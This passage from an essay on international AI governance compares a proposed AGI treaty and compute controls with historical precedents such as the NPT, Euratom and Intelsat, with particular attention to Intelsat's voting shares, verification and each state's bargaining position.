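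That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea resumed its withdrawal and said it had only one day's notice left to give. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises the treaty and the IAEA for creating agreed rules that inspectors verify and enforce. The North Korean case supports the claim about verification, since the inspectors noticed the discrepancy early. But enforcement depended on the great powers, and China was unwilling to push its neighbour towards collapse. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto for such cases, though even without a veto, some state would have had to risk war to enforce the rules.

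The NPT has nevertheless worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances deserve much of the credit. West Germany and Japan could forgo nuclear weapons more easily because the United States had promised to defend them. A state outside an AI monopoly would want a comparable promise, and Forethought's pledge not to violate anyone's sovereignty is much weaker than that.

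The treaty also bans a weapon that most governments never wanted and that has no civilian use. A country can run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in frontier AI, because the same model may diagnose patients and find weaknesses in a foreign network. A state that gave up frontier training would lose its own means of developing both abilities.

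AI is easier to pool than nuclear technology in one respect. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada could not take the reactor back. An AI project can sell access over a network without handing over the weights, and it can end the service at any time.

### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is the model for Forethought's AGI treaty. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. It chose to share them because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and because it did not want the telephone company AT&T to own the network.

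In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European governments signed interim agreements for a single global satellite system. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their expected use and voted in the same proportion. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, held the American votes and ran the system.

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1%. It says that later members could take no more than 17% in total, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, since 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%. The quota list that the founders signed in 1964 gave COMSAT 61%, and 83% of that is 50.6%, so 61% is almost certainly the correct opening share.

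The United States could block any decision, but it could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required other members to add votes worth 12.5 percentage points to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the members settled most matters unanimously.

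The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system. In exchange they got a promise to renegotiate, and everyone expected the renegotiation to favour them as their technology improved. The United States called the conference in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and moved management of the system from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

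Members also won more freedom to compete. The interim agreements had committed them to a single system, but after 1973 a member could build a separate one if it first consulted Intelsat, which could recommend against the plan but not forbid it.

For a few years the United States still had a more effective veto, because it controlled the rockets. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a pair of French and German satellites, only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Chip controls might likewise work for some years and then weaken, because they give every excluded country a reason to make its own chips.

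Intelsat's members lost some authority over international communications for a time, but they gained access to a network that most of them could not have built, and they could leave without losing telephone service. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share power it could have kept. It is much weaker evidence that the country will give up more later. When the Americans negotiated the interim agreements, they expected their lead to shrink, so an early majority was worth more to them than a later one. If AI helps build better AI, the leader could be further ahead when the interim treaty ends, and the other members would have less to bargain with. Forethought acknowledges that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to accept such a deal.

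Satellites also relayed people's messages but did not do their work, and the armed forces set up separate systems for secret communications. A European government that lost a vote at Intelsat might have paid more for telephone calls, whereas losing a vote on frontier AI could affect nearly every ministry.

### How close is AI to any of them?

| Case | Breadth of use at the time | Leader's head start | How easy was cheating to detect? | What could a refusing state do? |
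|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Bombs, with power stations still to come | About four years | Large plants were hard to hide, small stocks easier | Build its own bomb |
| Coal and Steel Community | Most of heavy industry | None | Easy | Keep its own mines and mills |
| Euratom | Power and research | Small | Fairly easy, since inspectors could weigh the material | Run its own civilian programme |
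| NPT | Weapons only | Large over most states | Tests were obvious, secret plants less so | Rely on an ally, or build a bomb and face sanctions |
| Intelsat | Long-distance calls and television | Several years | Very easy | Use cables, and later its own satellites |
| AI monopoly | Possibly most kinds of work | Months over the nearest rivals, years over most states | Large clusters are easy to find, small ones hard | Use older or open models, or train in secret |

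The United States had a large lead both times, but the Soviet Union refused to pool nuclear technology in 1946 and the Europeans agreed to join Intelsat in 1964. They responded differently mainly because their prospects of catching up differed. The Soviet Union could build a bomb within a few years, whereas the Europeans had no rocket that could launch a satellite to compete with Intelsat's. China today is in a similar position to the Soviet Union then, since it trains large models and is only months behind. Malawi is closer to the Europeans of 1964 but has less to offer. The Netherlands has a stronger bargaining position than the Europeans had, because the United States needs ASML's lithography machines but did not need European technology to build Intelsat.

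Agreeing to pool a technology is harder when it has many uses, but it is still possible. Almost every industry in Western Europe used coal and steel, yet six governments accepted decisions about them that no single government could block. The six were near equals, were subject to a shared court, and kept control of their own armies.

The strongest argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology is that the largest training runs would be hard to hide. Belfield expects that the largest run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He adds that the case for his proposals would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to achieve the same results with much less computation. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) similarly thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that threatens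 serious harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that others can monitor.

Much of today's AI does not meet those conditions. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This is a good objection to treating all AI like uranium, but a weaker one to a ban that covers only the largest training runs. Hatz notes that a poor match can also be useful, because it can teach us why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

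The order in which states give up powers would matter for AI as it did in 1946. On inspection, MIRI's draft comes closest to what the Soviet Union asked for, since every party would have to declare its large clusters within the same 120 days. Intelsat for AGI would let the United States start with most of the votes and half the computing power, and would leave the permanent terms for later. The United States would probably find the second proposal easier to sign, but China would have much the same reason to refuse it as the Soviet Union had to refuse the Baruch Plan.
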